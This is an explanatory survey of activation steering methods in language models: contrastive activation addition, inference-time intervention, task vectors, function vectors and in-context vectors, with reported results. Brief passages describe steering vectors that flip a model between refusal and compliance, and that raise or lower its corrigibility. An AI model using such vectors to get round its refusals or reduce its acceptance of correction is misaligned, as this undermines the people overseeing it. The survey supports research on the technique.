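# Activation steering for instruction following, in-context learning and differential privacy

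## What activation steering is and how it spread beyond truthfulness

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without changing its weights, the numbers set during training. As a model processes text, it computes intermediate numbers called activations. Steering alters some of these, usually by adding another list of numbers called a steering vector. The technique became widely known in 2023 through an attempt to make models answer more truthfully. Researchers have since used it to make models follow formatting instructions and length limits, to replace worked examples in a prompt, and to let models learn from private records under a formal privacy guarantee.

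### Where the vector goes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from the ones before it. It first turns each token into a vector. In Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta model used in much of the research on steering, that vector has 4,096 entries.

The vectors then pass through 32 layers in this model. Each layer has 32 attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another's. This is how the end of a sentence comes to depend on its beginning. The layer's feed-forward network then works on each position separately.

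Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. The running total at each token position is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits each layer's contribution into two additions, first the attention output and then the feed-forward output. The model computes its prediction from the final total.

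Steering is possible because layers pass information forward by adding to a shared total. Someone outside the model can add to that total too, and the later layers will process the addition exactly as if an earlier layer had produced it.

### Building a vector and adding it

The standard recipe needs two sets of inputs that differ in the one respect of interest, for example prompts about safe code and prompts about malicious code. The researcher runs both sets through the model, records the residual stream at one chosen layer, averages the recordings within each set and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a difference in means. To use it, the researcher multiplies it by a number, the steering strength, and adds it at the chosen layer while the model works on a new prompt:

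h' = h + λv

Here h is the residual stream at one token, v is the steering vector, λ is the steering strength (some papers write α), and h' is what the rest of the model receives.

Suppose the residual stream had three entries instead of thousands. If it averages (3, 1, 1) on inputs that show the behaviour and (1, 2, 1) on the contrasting inputs, the difference is v = (2, −1, 0). The third entry is zero because its average is the same in both sets. The inputs are matched closely so that whatever they share cancels in this way. If a new prompt gives h = (0.5, 1, 2), then at λ = 2 the model continues from (0.5 + 4, 1 − 2, 2 + 0) = (4.5, −1, 2). At λ = −1 it continues from (−1.5, 2, 2), which pushes it towards the opposite behaviour.

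The formula leaves the strength λ open. Too small a value has no visible effect, and too large a value makes the text incoherent. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) explains why, using a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly and in which every concept is a separate set of tokens. Each token has a score M, its average log-probability after the positive contexts minus its average log-probability after the negative ones. Steering this model multiplies each token's original probability by e^(λM) and rescales the results to sum to one. At moderate λ, the target concept's tokens gain probability relative to the rest. As λ grows, the few tokens with the highest M take up nearly all the probability, so most of the concept's other tokens rise in probability, peak and then fall. The useful middle range of λ shifts from prompt to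 prompt, which makes any single fixed value a compromise. The paper also reports tests of these predictions on eleven language models, which showed the same rise and fall in practical models.

A strength of 2 also means different things in different papers, because the typical length of the residual stream changes with depth and with the model. The same vector can be a small change at one layer and a large one at the next. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) therefore also reports the length of the added vector as a fraction of the residual stream's typical length at that layer.

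Researchers typically choose the layer by trying many, measuring the effect of each on held-out questions and keeping the best. The best layer in one model is a poor guide to the best layer in another. Across seven behaviours, Raj settled on layers 11 to 13 of 32 in Llama 2 7B Chat, but layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B Instruct.

### Inference-time intervention

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) started from a gap in LLaMA-7B's performance on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions written to tempt a model into common misconceptions. A simple classifier that took the model's activations as input could sort true answers from false ones with an accuracy about 40 percentage points above the model's own accuracy when generating answers. If the activations already contained the information needed to answer truthfully, changing them might make the model's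 answers more truthful.

They steered individual attention heads rather than the whole residual stream. For every head in every layer, they trained a linear classifier to label a question-and-answer pair as true or false from that head's activation at the last token. Many of the classifiers did no better than chance, but the best, for a head in the 14th layer, reached 83.3% accuracy on held-out pairs. They kept the 48 heads with the most accurate classifiers and, at each token the model generated, shifted those heads' activations along the difference in means between true and false answers. They preferred a shift of 15 standard deviations of each head's activations along that direction. On LLaMA-7B, this scored 42.3%, compared with 34.8% for a less simple method that used the classifier's weights as the direction and 30.5% for the unsteered model.

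In the best-known result, steering raised the TruthfulQA score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B with additional training on instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. This score is the share of answers that are truthful multiplied by the share that are informative, although Li and colleagues call it truthfulness in their abstract. The truthful share alone rose from 32.7% to 66.6%. TruthfulQA uses the product because a model can get a perfect score for truth by answering "I have no comment" to every question.

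Steering also reduced helpfulness through that loophole. As Li and colleagues raised the steering strength, LLaMA-7B answered "no comment" more often, and the combined score rose and then fell. In Vicuna, another model built on LLaMA-7B, steering raised the truthful share from 55.6% to 88.6% but the combined score only from 51.5% to 74.0%. Dividing the combined score by the truthful share gives an informative share of about 93% before steering and 84% after. Li and colleagues left the choice of strength to the user, who should raise it if false replies are the main worry and lower it if helpfulness matters too.

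The same paper also compared steering with prompting, a less famous result that matters more for later work. With 5% of the questions available to learn from, steering raised LLaMA-7B's combined score from 30.5% to 43.5%. Putting worked examples in the prompt raised it to 49.5%, and doing both raised it to 51.4%.

These scores are now out of date. Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, reimplemented the method on the newer Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which gave truthful and informative answers 59.0% of the time without steering and 56.0% with the best steering setting. On 100 questions a three-point gap is noise, so the result is better read as no gain than as harm. Prompting the same model to reason before answering raised its score from 61.0% to 73.0% on 200 questions. Steering does look harmful in one of the experiments in *REAL* (2025),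 where inference-time intervention lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on a multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA from 40.2% to 24.5%, though it raised the scores of older Llama models. A likely reason, given in *Steering When Necessary* (2025), is that the method applies the same push to every answer, including those that were already right. A model that is right more often has more correct answers that the push could spoil.

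### Contrastive activation addition

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) describes the simpler version that later researchers copied, which drops the search over heads and works on the residual stream directly. (Later papers often cite this work under the first author's other surname, Rimsky.) The researchers took multiple-choice questions with two options, one showing a behaviour and one showing its opposite, and made two copies of each question that differed only in the final token, "A" or "B". They recorded the residual stream at that token, took the difference between the two copies, and averaged the differences over hundreds of questions. At run time they added the resulting vector at one layer, at every token position after the user's prompt.

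The procedure isn't specific to truthfulness. The paper tests it on seven behaviours, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), refusal, hallucination and corrigibility (willingness to accept human correction). It needs no training, and making a vector took under five minutes on one graphics processor. The method probably owes most of its influence to being general and needing little compute.

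In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the corrigibility vector at strength 1 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Steering also added to the effect of instructions. With a system prompt asking for corrigibility, the probability was 0.79, and adding the vector raised it to 0.93. Panickssery and colleagues describe the effect as consistent across behaviours, which slightly overstates it, because adding the sycophancy vector in the same test lowered the sycophancy score from 0.63 to 0.60 instead of raising it. For free-form answers, which GPT-4 graded, they had to limit the strength because larger values made the text worse. Most vectors did little harm to performance on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but subtracting the hallucination vector lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 0.63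 to 0.57.

Later tests found worse side effects. Raj repeated the method on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, choosing for each model, behaviour and direction of steering the strongest setting that kept losses on three general benchmarks within a fixed limit. The behavioural effects held up almost exactly on fresh questions, and random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. But with a limit of one percentage point, 32 of the 56 combinations allowed no steering at all, and only 9 of the remaining 24 passed on fresh data. (The test is conservative, so sampling noise accounts for some of the failures.) With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 passed. Even those settings lowered scores by about ten points on average on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that was not among the three benchmarks, although only 14 of the 56 individual results showed a drop clearly larger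 than noise.

Steering worked less reliably in free-form writing than on two-option questions. Sycophancy rose when Raj added its vector and fell when Raj subtracted it. But adding the refusal vector did not increase refusals, and the hallucination vector slightly increased hallucination whether Raj added or subtracted it.

A steering vector's effect also depends on the contrasting inputs used to build it. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) note that difference-in-means vectors can stop working when the prompt changes, or push a model the wrong way. They built seven refusal vectors with the same method from seven datasets, then measured the share of prompts each vector could flip, from refusal to compliance or back, at some steering strength. On Tülu-3-8B, that share ranged from 73% to 99%, depending only on the data.

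### Tasks, constraints and private data

Sycophancy and refusal are broad dispositions. The later uses aim at something more specific, and two of them need a definition first.

In-context learning is when a model performs a task shown by examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. A model given "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:" continues with "Lima" without being told to name capitals. Each example is called a demonstration, and a prompt without any is called zero-shot. A constraint is a checkable requirement on the output that can be added to almost any request. One example from *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) is "Answer using at most three sentences", which a program can check by counting the sentences.

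Researchers working on task vectors and function vectors want a vector to make the model perform a task without demonstrations in the prompt. Stolfo and colleagues want a vector to enforce a constraint, whether or not the prompt states it. Goel, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *PSA*, want to keep the data averaged into a vector private, so that someone who questions the steered model cannot tell with any confidence whether that data included a particular patient's record.

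## Replacing worked examples with a single vector

Demonstrations are a convenient way to give a model a task, but the model has to process them again for every query, and a prompt can hold only a limited number. In October 2023 two groups independently showed that a single vector can reproduce much of their effect. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, took an activation from a prompt with demonstrations and wrote it into a prompt without any. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built a vector from the outputs of a few attention heads and added it to the model's activations.

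### Separating learning from applying

Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a language model can answer "Yellow". Hendel and colleagues proposed that this happens in two stages. The first stage, A, turns the demonstrations S into a vector θ, the task vector. The second stage, f, applies θ to the query x. If T is the whole model, the proposal is

T([S, x]) = f(x; θ), with θ = A(S)

Here θ depends only on the demonstrations, and f has access to the demonstrations only through θ. A transformer could instead, for instance, compare the query with each demonstration and copy the answer from the most similar one, in which case no single summary prepared in advance could replace the demonstrations.

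Hendel and colleagues put the boundary between the stages at some layer L, at the position of the last arrow. The first L layers compute θ there, and the remaining layers use it. In an ordinary run, however, neither stage is isolated. The arrow comes after "Corn", so attention can mix information about corn into θ. After layer L, attention can also still fetch information straight from "Apple → Red". They closed both gaps by running the model twice:

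1. Run the model on the demonstrations with an unrelated query, "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →". Record the residual stream at the last arrow after layer L. This is θ.
2. Run the model on "Corn →" alone. At layer L, overwrite the residual stream at the arrow with θ, and let the remaining layers finish.

"Plum" is the dummy query, and the overwriting is known as patching. The first run never contains "Corn" and the second never contains a demonstration. If the second run still produces "Yellow", the information that the task is about colours must have come through θ. (Hendel and colleagues also tried blocking attention to the query instead of using a dummy, but this worked poorly.)

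They chose L for each model by comparing layers on a development set. Accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in models of different sizes and depths. A peak in the middle is to be expected, because at an early layer the model has had few layers in which to gather the rule at the arrow's position, and at a late layer that position may already hold the answer for plums.

The tests covered 18 tasks with one-token answers, such as giving the next letter of the alphabet, translating a word from French, forming a plural and naming a country's capital. Across seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, the patched runs kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy that the same model reached with demonstrations. Without demonstrations or patching, the models answered only 10 to 20% of the questions correctly. LLaMA 13B, for example, averaged 87% accuracy over the 18 tasks with demonstrations,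 79% with the task vector and 15% with neither.

For some models and tasks, the vector worked much less well than the averages suggest. LLaMA 13B formed past tenses as well with the vector as with demonstrations. But Pythia 2.8B translated English words into Spanish correctly only 26% of the time with the vector, compared with 76% with demonstrations. GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, converted letters to lower case correctly 100% of the time with demonstrations but only 46% with the vector.

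### What a task vector contains

If θ represents the task, it should change little when the demonstrations or the dummy query change. Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors for each task in LLaMA 7B, varying both. Vectors for the same task were closer together than vectors for different tasks, and each task's vectors formed a distinct cluster.

They also converted each vector into words by treating it as the model's final residual stream and reading off the most probable tokens. For French-to-English translation in LLaMA 13B, the top 20 tokens included "English" and "translate", neither of which was in the prompt. This evidence is limited, because the same procedure on Pythia 12B gave mostly single letters and common words such as "in" and "the", even though patching worked in that model too. A vector can evidently encode a task even when this method doesn't produce words that describe it.

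In the most informative experiment, Hendel and colleagues kept the demonstrations of one task in the prompt and patched in a task vector from another task with the same kind of input, so that the vector conflicted with the demonstrations.

| Task in the prompt | Task of the injected vector | Accuracy on the prompt's task, no injection | Accuracy on the injected task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Upper case | 0.92 | 0.77 |
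| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Past tense | "-ing" form | 0.96 | 0.95 |

In these runs the later layers had access to the demonstrations, and the model still mostly performed the injected task. That supports the two-stage account more directly than the accuracy figures do, because those came from runs without demonstrations. However, these runs covered only three pairs of easy tasks. Hendel and colleagues also acknowledged that the whole study used one-token answers and did not settle whether harder tasks would need more than one vector.

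### Finding the heads that carry the task

Todd and colleagues began with a similar observation. They averaged GPT-J's residual stream at the last token over many prompts that demonstrated antonyms, then added the average at layer 12 while the model processed a new word with no demonstrations. The model produced the antonym 24.3% of the time. The average therefore contained information about the task, but probably a lot else, since the residual stream at that position holds everything the earlier layers have added.

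To get a cleaner vector, they looked for the components that carry information about the task to the last token. Only attention heads move information between positions, so they limited the search to heads. The procedure has five steps.

**Average each head's output.** For a task t, take a set P_t of prompts, each with ten demonstrations and a query that the model answers correctly. Write a_j(p) for what head j adds to the residual stream at the last token of prompt p. Its average for the task is

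ā_j(t) = (1/|P_t|) Σ a_j(p), summed over the prompts p in P_t

**Shuffling the answers spoils the demonstrations** because the answers no longer match their inputs. For example, "hot → cold, big → small, tall → short" might become "hot → short, big → cold, tall → small". A shuffled prompt, written p̃, gives the model little evidence that the task is antonyms, so the model usually gives the query's right answer, y, a lower probability.

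**Restore one head at a time.** Run the model on the shuffled prompt, but replace the output of head j with its average from the good prompts. The resulting change in the probability of y is the causal indirect effect (CIE) of that head:

CIE_j(p̃) = f(p̃, with a_j replaced by ā_j(t))[y] − f(p̃)[y]

where f(p̃)[y] is the probability that the model gives to y after prompt p̃. If "clean →" gets the answer "dirty" with probability 0.10 on the shuffled prompt and 0.15 after the replacement, the head's effect is 0.05.

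Todd and colleagues ranked the heads by their average effect over all shuffled prompts and all tasks, and kept the highest-ranked heads as a set A. They kept 10 of 448 heads for GPT-J and 100 of 5,120 for Llama 2 70B.

**Add up the averages.** The function vector for task t is the sum of the selected heads' average outputs, and using it means adding it to the residual stream h at the last token:

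v_t = Σ ā_j(t), summed over the heads j in A

h' = h + v_t

In a given model, the set of heads is the same for every task, and only their average outputs change. Unlike a difference in means, the method subtracts nothing. It uses the shuffled prompts only to choose the heads.

The vector works because it combines small contributions from many heads, none of which has a large effect. The highest average effect of any single head was about 0.053 in GPT-J and about 0.037 in Llama 2 70B.

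### How demonstrations combine in the vector

The selected heads attend mostly to the answers in the demonstrations. This resembles the behaviour of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. But only three of GPT-J's ten selected heads clearly behaved like induction heads on random repeated text. According to Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Yin and Steinhardt compared function-vector heads with induction heads across twelve models and found that function-vector heads matter more for in-context learning, especially in larger models.

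More recent research has shown how these heads combine several demonstrations. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, made a separate vector v_i for each demonstration by letting the last token attend only to that demonstration and the query. They then checked whether a weighted sum of these vectors reproduced the vector from the full prompt:

v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_nv_n

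The sum closely matched the real vector. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was at least 0.925. The reconstructed vector also recovered most of the real vector's effect on accuracy in ordinary prompts.

Some demonstrations count more than others. A demonstration is ambiguous if it fits more than one rule. For example, if the task is to put a word in upper case and the input is already in upper case, the pair also fits plain copying. The heads gave more attention to demonstrations that fit only one rule, and this preference grew when the model could compare demonstrations with one another. A function vector is therefore close to an average of its examples, weighted towards the informative ones.

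Some heads that respond to the task make the correct answer less likely. Wang gave three small Pythia models pairs of digits labelled A or B under a hidden rule, and sorted the task-sensitive heads by whether they supported or suppressed the correct label. Switching off the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule type. In one model, the heads that suppressed correct answers on one rule task supported them on an antonym task. This suggests that a fixed set of heads, as in Todd and colleagues' method, may not be the best choice for every task.

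### Accuracy without demonstrations

Todd and colleagues reported their main results on six tasks: giving an antonym, capitalising a word, naming a country's capital, translating an English word into French, forming the past tense and forming the plural. They added each vector about a third of the way through the model. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on zero-shot prompts and on prompts with ten shuffled demonstrations.

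| Model and tasks | Zero-shot | Zero-shot with vector | Shuffled | Shuffled with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, six tasks | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-NeoX, six tasks | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2 70B, six tasks | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |
| GPT-J, 34 further tasks | – | 46.1 | – | 80.4 |
| Llama 2 70B, 34 further tasks | – | 74.2 | – | 93.0 |

For comparison, adding the plain average of the residual stream to GPT-J gave only 9.5% on zero-shot prompts, so most of the gain came from selecting heads. The vectors did much better on shuffled prompts than on zero-shot ones, probably because shuffled demonstrations still show the task's format and the kind of answer it needs, so the vector has less to supply.

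Average scores were lower on the other 34 tasks, so the six main tasks were a favourable sample. In GPT-J the vector had little effect on four tasks: putting a word's first letter in lower case, naming an athlete's sport, finding synonyms and judging the sentiment of a film review. Results also varied a lot across the six main tasks. In one test on GPT-J, the vector for capitals scored 83.2% and the one for past tenses scored 19.7%.

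These scores count only queries that the model already answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so the 57.5% for GPT-J is the share of those successes that the vector reproduced. Todd and colleagues repeated the zero-shot test on GPT-J without this filter and found very similar results, with slight drops on a few tasks, so the filter doesn't seem to have created the effect. It does make their scores hard to compare with those of Hendel and colleagues, who counted the failures too. Scoring was also lenient for answers longer than one token, because only the first token had to be right.

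### From templates to ordinary prose

A vector would be of limited use if it worked only in prompts formatted like those it came from. Todd and colleagues extracted their vectors from question-and-answer prompts, then tested them on GPT-J in 20 other formats, including some with labels such as "Input" and "Output" or a plain arrow. Adding the vectors raised average zero-shot accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0%, although accuracy with them varied widely between formats.

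They also put query words into ordinary sentences and added the vector at the end of the prompt and at every token the model generated. GPT-J normally continued "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with a definition or an association, and produced an antonym only 0.3% of the time. Adding the antonym vector raised this to 67.7%, the highest rate across five such sentences; the lowest was 46.0%. The French vector was less successful, at 19.0% to 51.2%. Given the opening "When you think of Netherlands,", GPT-J wrote about Amsterdam with the capitals vector and about tulips and windmills without it.

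With the French vector, the model sometimes translated the word in question and then continued in French for the rest of the sentence. Todd and colleagues' demonstrations had shown only single words, so the vector held something broader than the task they intended.

Changing the labels in a prompt is a mild test, and function vectors do worse on harsher ones. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) extracted function vectors for seven relations, including antonyms and plurals, from open-ended prompts in English, open-ended prompts in another language and English multiple-choice questions. In models of the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, the open-ended and multiple-choice vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal. If the vectors encoded only the relation, they should have been similar across all three kinds of prompt.

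In one example, Llama 3.1 70B received the query "salty" in a prompt that mixed antonyms with translations into French. The antonym vector from English open-ended prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French prompts raised the probability of tokens that begin French words. The vector from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because the answers to those questions began with a bracket.

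Opiełka and colleagues also built an alternative called a concept vector, using heads whose outputs were similar whenever the relation was the same, even across formats. Concept vectors from the three sources raised "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points. They were more consistent across formats than function vectors, but had a smaller effect when the formats matched. The two methods selected almost entirely different heads. A function vector is therefore better understood as representing a task in a particular format than an abstract concept, and anyone building one would do well to use demonstrations that resemble the prompts it will be applied to.

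### Why the vector is not simply the answer

Some of these results may have a less interesting explanation. In older models that represent each word by a vector, subtracting "France" from "Paris" gives an offset that, when added to any country, roughly gives its capital. A function vector might be only an offset of this kind, or it might only make every capital city a more likely output.

Todd and colleagues ruled out the offset with a short argument about antonyms. Suppose that adding one fixed vector v to any word gave its antonym. Then

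big + v = small

small + v = big

One function vector can make a model produce antonyms in both directions. Adding a fixed vector v to the word's own vector couldn't do this, because if big + v = small and small + v = big, then big + 2v = big, so v = 0 and adding it changes nothing. Similarly, a single vector takes Monday to Tuesday and also Sunday to Monday. The vector must therefore trigger a computation whose result depends on the query.

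The effect of layer choice also suggests that function vectors trigger further processing rather than just push the model towards certain words. They worked best in the early and middle layers and had almost no effect when Todd and colleagues added them after about two thirds of the model's depth. A simple push towards certain words should work at least as well near the end, where few layers remain to undo it, but a vector that triggers further processing needs enough later layers to carry it out.

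They also tested directly whether the vector works by pushing the model towards certain words. They built new vectors that, when converted into words, gave the same 100 top tokens with the same probabilities as the original. With these vectors, GPT-J's accuracy on antonyms fell from 48.2% to 4.8%. On capitals it fell less, from 83.2% to 58.1%, so the list of likely cities does seem to account for part of the effect in that task. But the effect of the capitals vector also depends on the country in the query. When the query was South Africa, the vector strongly raised the probability of tokens that begin "Pretoria", "Johannesburg" and "Cape Town", and raised "London" and "Moscow" much less.

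### Adding vectors to combine tasks

If each vector stands for a task, then arithmetic on vectors might produce new tasks. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists. Given "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", one task is to copy the first item (Italy), another is to copy the last item (France), and a third is to give the capital of the first (Rome). To get the capital of the last item (Paris), they computed

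Last-Capital = Last-Copy + First-Capital − First-Copy

The subtraction should remove "take the first item" and "copy it", leaving "take the last item" and "name its capital". They compared the composed vector with ten demonstrations of the combined task, and with a function vector extracted from those demonstrations in the usual way. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three of the eight combined tasks, this time over all queries, including those the model gets wrong with demonstrations.

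| Task, applied to the last item | Model | Ten demonstrations | Task's own vector | Composed vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | GPT-J | 32 | 15 | 60 |
| Capital | Llama 2 13B | 86 | 73 | 37 |
| Capital | Llama 2 70B | 81 | 91 | 94 |
| French translation | GPT-J | 45 | 16 | 6 |
| French translation | Llama 2 13B | 75 | 32 | 12 |
| French translation | Llama 2 70B | 84 | 13 | 17 |
| Past tense | GPT-J | 89 | 18 | 29 |
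| Past tense | Llama 2 13B | 96 | 22 | 24 |
| Past tense | Llama 2 70B | 98 | 93 | 94 |

In the best-known result, shown in the first row, the composed vector was nearly twice as accurate as ten demonstrations. This advantage isn't general, because the same sum did much worse than demonstrations in Llama 2 13B, and translation failed in all three models.

In Llama 2 70B, the largest model, the composed vector did at least as well as the vector extracted directly from demonstrations on all eight tasks, and at most 8 percentage points better. Where the composed vector failed, as with French, the direct vector had failed too, so the arithmetic was not the cause. In the two smaller models, the composed vector could be much better or much worse than the direct one, with no obvious way to predict which.

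Todd and colleagues suggest that the method works when the parts are of different kinds, one for selecting a word from the prompt and one for transforming it. *Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention* (2025) instead combines two transformations, adding a trained vector for antonyms to one for French translation to get the French antonym of an English word. The sum was competitive with a vector trained directly on the combined task from ten samples, though the directly trained vector did better.

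### Overwriting an activation and adding to it

Both 2023 methods change the residual stream at the last token of a short prompt. Patching in a task vector replaces the old value, while a function vector is added to it. For example, if the residual stream is (1, 0, 2) and the vector is (2, −1, 0), patching gives (2, −1, 0) and adding gives (3, −1, 2).

Overwriting therefore erases whatever the model had computed at that position. This does less harm than it might seem to, because the query's own tokens are at other positions, and later layers can still read them. Overwriting also leaves no steering strength to choose. Adding preserves the earlier work, but the vector then has to compete with it, and its length matters. Todd and colleagues could add theirs without any multiplier, probably because a sum of typical head outputs is already of about the size that the later layers normally receive.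 (In-context vectors, another method from late 2023, add at every layer.)

The operation used to insert a vector has to suit that vector. A task vector is a whole residual stream, meant to replace another. Todd and colleagues added an average residual stream to GPT-J and got 9.5% accuracy, whereas Hendel and colleagues overwrote the residual stream of the same model and kept most of its in-context accuracy. The gap is large, but the comparison is loose because the two studies used different tasks, layers and scoring.

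*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) tested both methods on the same data, using GPT-J and the newer Qwen3-4B. One task was to identify the negating word in a sentence, and the other was to identify the negation's scope, the part of the sentence it applies to. In "I do not call customer service often", the negating word is "not" and the scope is "call customer service often". The paper kept only queries that the model answered correctly with ten demonstrations.

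On the negating word, both methods reached about 90% accuracy in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B. Function vectors worked best in the middle layers and task vectors in the late ones. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that one explanation is that adding a function vector late can't correct what earlier layers have computed, whereas overwriting with a task vector can replace it. A simpler possible explanation for this task is that the answer was always "not", "no" or "n't", so a late activation copied from another prompt may have carried the answer rather than the task. On scope, accuracy was between 0 and 50%, and task vectors did better than function vectors.

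### Models that process images

Later researchers have extended both approaches to models that take images as well as text. Demonstrations are especially long for these models, because a single image can use up hundreds of tokens. Multimodal task vectors, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, follow the overwriting approach. According to *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026), the method averages the outputs of every attention head over many batches of demonstrations, learns by trial and error which heads to change, and replaces those heads' outputs with the averages when a new query arrives. The averages can draw on hundreds of examples, more than would fit in the prompt. *Where and What Matters* (2025) also overwrites activations at selected places, and tests this on five benchmarks of questions about images.

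*Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (Fu, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) applied the method of Todd and colleagues, almost unchanged, to relations between objects in a picture, such as which object is above the lamp. The spoiled demonstrations paired each query object with one in the wrong relation to it. In both OpenFlamingo-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B, a few heads in the middle layers again had most of the effect, and Fu and colleagues summed the top ten.

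The extracted vectors improved zero-shot accuracy, but it was very low to begin with. Each artificial picture contained the query object and five others, so naming one of the five at random would be right 20% of the time. On pictures of objects that Fu and colleagues had held back from the earlier stages, Qwen3-VL scored 21.3% with four demonstrations and 23.3% with the extracted vector. The demonstrations barely helped this model, so there was little for the vector to capture.

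Much larger gains came from training. Fu and colleagues started with the extracted vector and adjusted it on 1,000 labelled pictures, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Qwen3-VL's accuracy on the held-back objects rose to 72.2%. OpenFlamingo, the older model, reached only 13.6%, compared with 9.4% with demonstrations. The Qwen3-VL result shows that the model can do the task well with the right vector, but finding that vector took far more labelled data than four demonstrations provide. The result therefore no longer shows that demonstrations create a good vector inside the model.

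Combining vectors worked here too. Fu and colleagues had vectors for above, below, left and right, and wanted to handle diagonal relations such as "above left". They used one example picture to set the mixture. Each of the four vectors got a weight in proportion to the probability of the example's correct answer when the model used that vector alone:

w_t = P(y₁ | x₁, v_t) / Σ P(y₁ | x₁, v_s), summed over the four vectors v_s

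Here x₁ and y₁ are the two objects in the example. The weighted sum then replaced the demonstrations in the prompt for a new picture. Qwen3-VL answered 45.1% of these questions correctly this way, compared with 28.7% with four ordinary demonstrations. OpenFlamingo answered 16.8% correctly, compared with 8.1%.

*Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026) continues the move from extracting vectors to training them. Its method trains two vectors for each task and adds them to the input embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, so there is no need to search for the best layer. The method did better than both in-context learning and task vectors in text and image models, and it takes the same compute to run as a prompt with no demonstrations.

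## Function vectors and in-context vectors tested on the same tasks

Todd and colleagues built function vectors for tasks with one short correct answer, such as naming a capital. At about the same time, Liu and colleagues proposed in-context vectors for uses that included changing a sentence's tone, such as making a toxic sentence polite. Both groups offered their vectors as substitutes for demonstrations, but their tasks were too different to compare the results. In *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024) ran both methods on the same set of tasks. Function vectors did better on tasks with a precise answer, and in-context vectors did better on those that called for a change of tone.

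### How an in-context vector is made

In-context vectors are computed from pairs of demonstration texts. The first text in each pair lacks the wanted behaviour and the second shows it, for example an insult and a polite version of the same sentence. At every layer, the researcher subtracts the first text's activation at the last token from the second's. Contrastive activation addition averages these differences, but an in-context vector, as Goel and colleagues describe it, is their first principal direction, the direction along which they vary most.

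Imagine each difference as a dot on a sheet of paper, and suppose the dots form a cloud shaped like a cigar. The first principal direction runs along the length of the cigar. The difference in means is the arrow from the origin to the cigar's centre. If all the pairs show the same change but some show it more strongly than others, the cigar points away from the origin and the two methods agree. Otherwise they can disagree completely. Take four differences, (3, 2), (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, −2). Their mean is (3, 0), which is what the four pairs have in common. But the first entry never varies, so the first principal direction is (0, 1), which is only what distinguishes the pairs from one another. (This measures variation around the centre of the cloud. Measured from the origin, the main direction here would be (1, 0), the same as the mean's.)

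A principal direction also has no sign, because a line runs both ways. According to its 2025 paper, the steering framework *EasySteer* checks which set of texts lies further along the direction and flips the direction if it's the wrong set.

Each layer has its own in-context vector, which the researcher multiplies by a steering strength and adds at every token position. This is a much broader intervention than adding a function vector, which changes only one layer.

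Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared the difference in means with the principal direction on seven behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, adding each vector at a single layer. The difference in means scored higher on all seven. It produced the corrigible answer to 90% of questions, compared with 68% for the principal direction, and on refusal the scores were 90% and 64%. Im and Li also proved that adding the difference in means to the negative activations brings them closer to their positive partners, in average squared distance, than adding any other single vector. Goel and colleagues, who used the principal direction as a baseline for private steering, also found it generally weaker than the difference in means.

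### Tasks and measures

Brumley and colleagues mainly used Llama 2 7B Chat. Their four precise tasks were to give an antonym, give a synonym, capitalise the first letter of a word and name a country's capital. The two behavioural tasks were to detoxify a sentence and to turn negative sentiment positive. The paper gives the total as seven tasks but describes six. For the behavioural data, GPT-4 rewrote very toxic sentences without the insults, which gave 1,057 pairs. It also shortened 1,000 one-star Yelp reviews and wrote a positive version of each.

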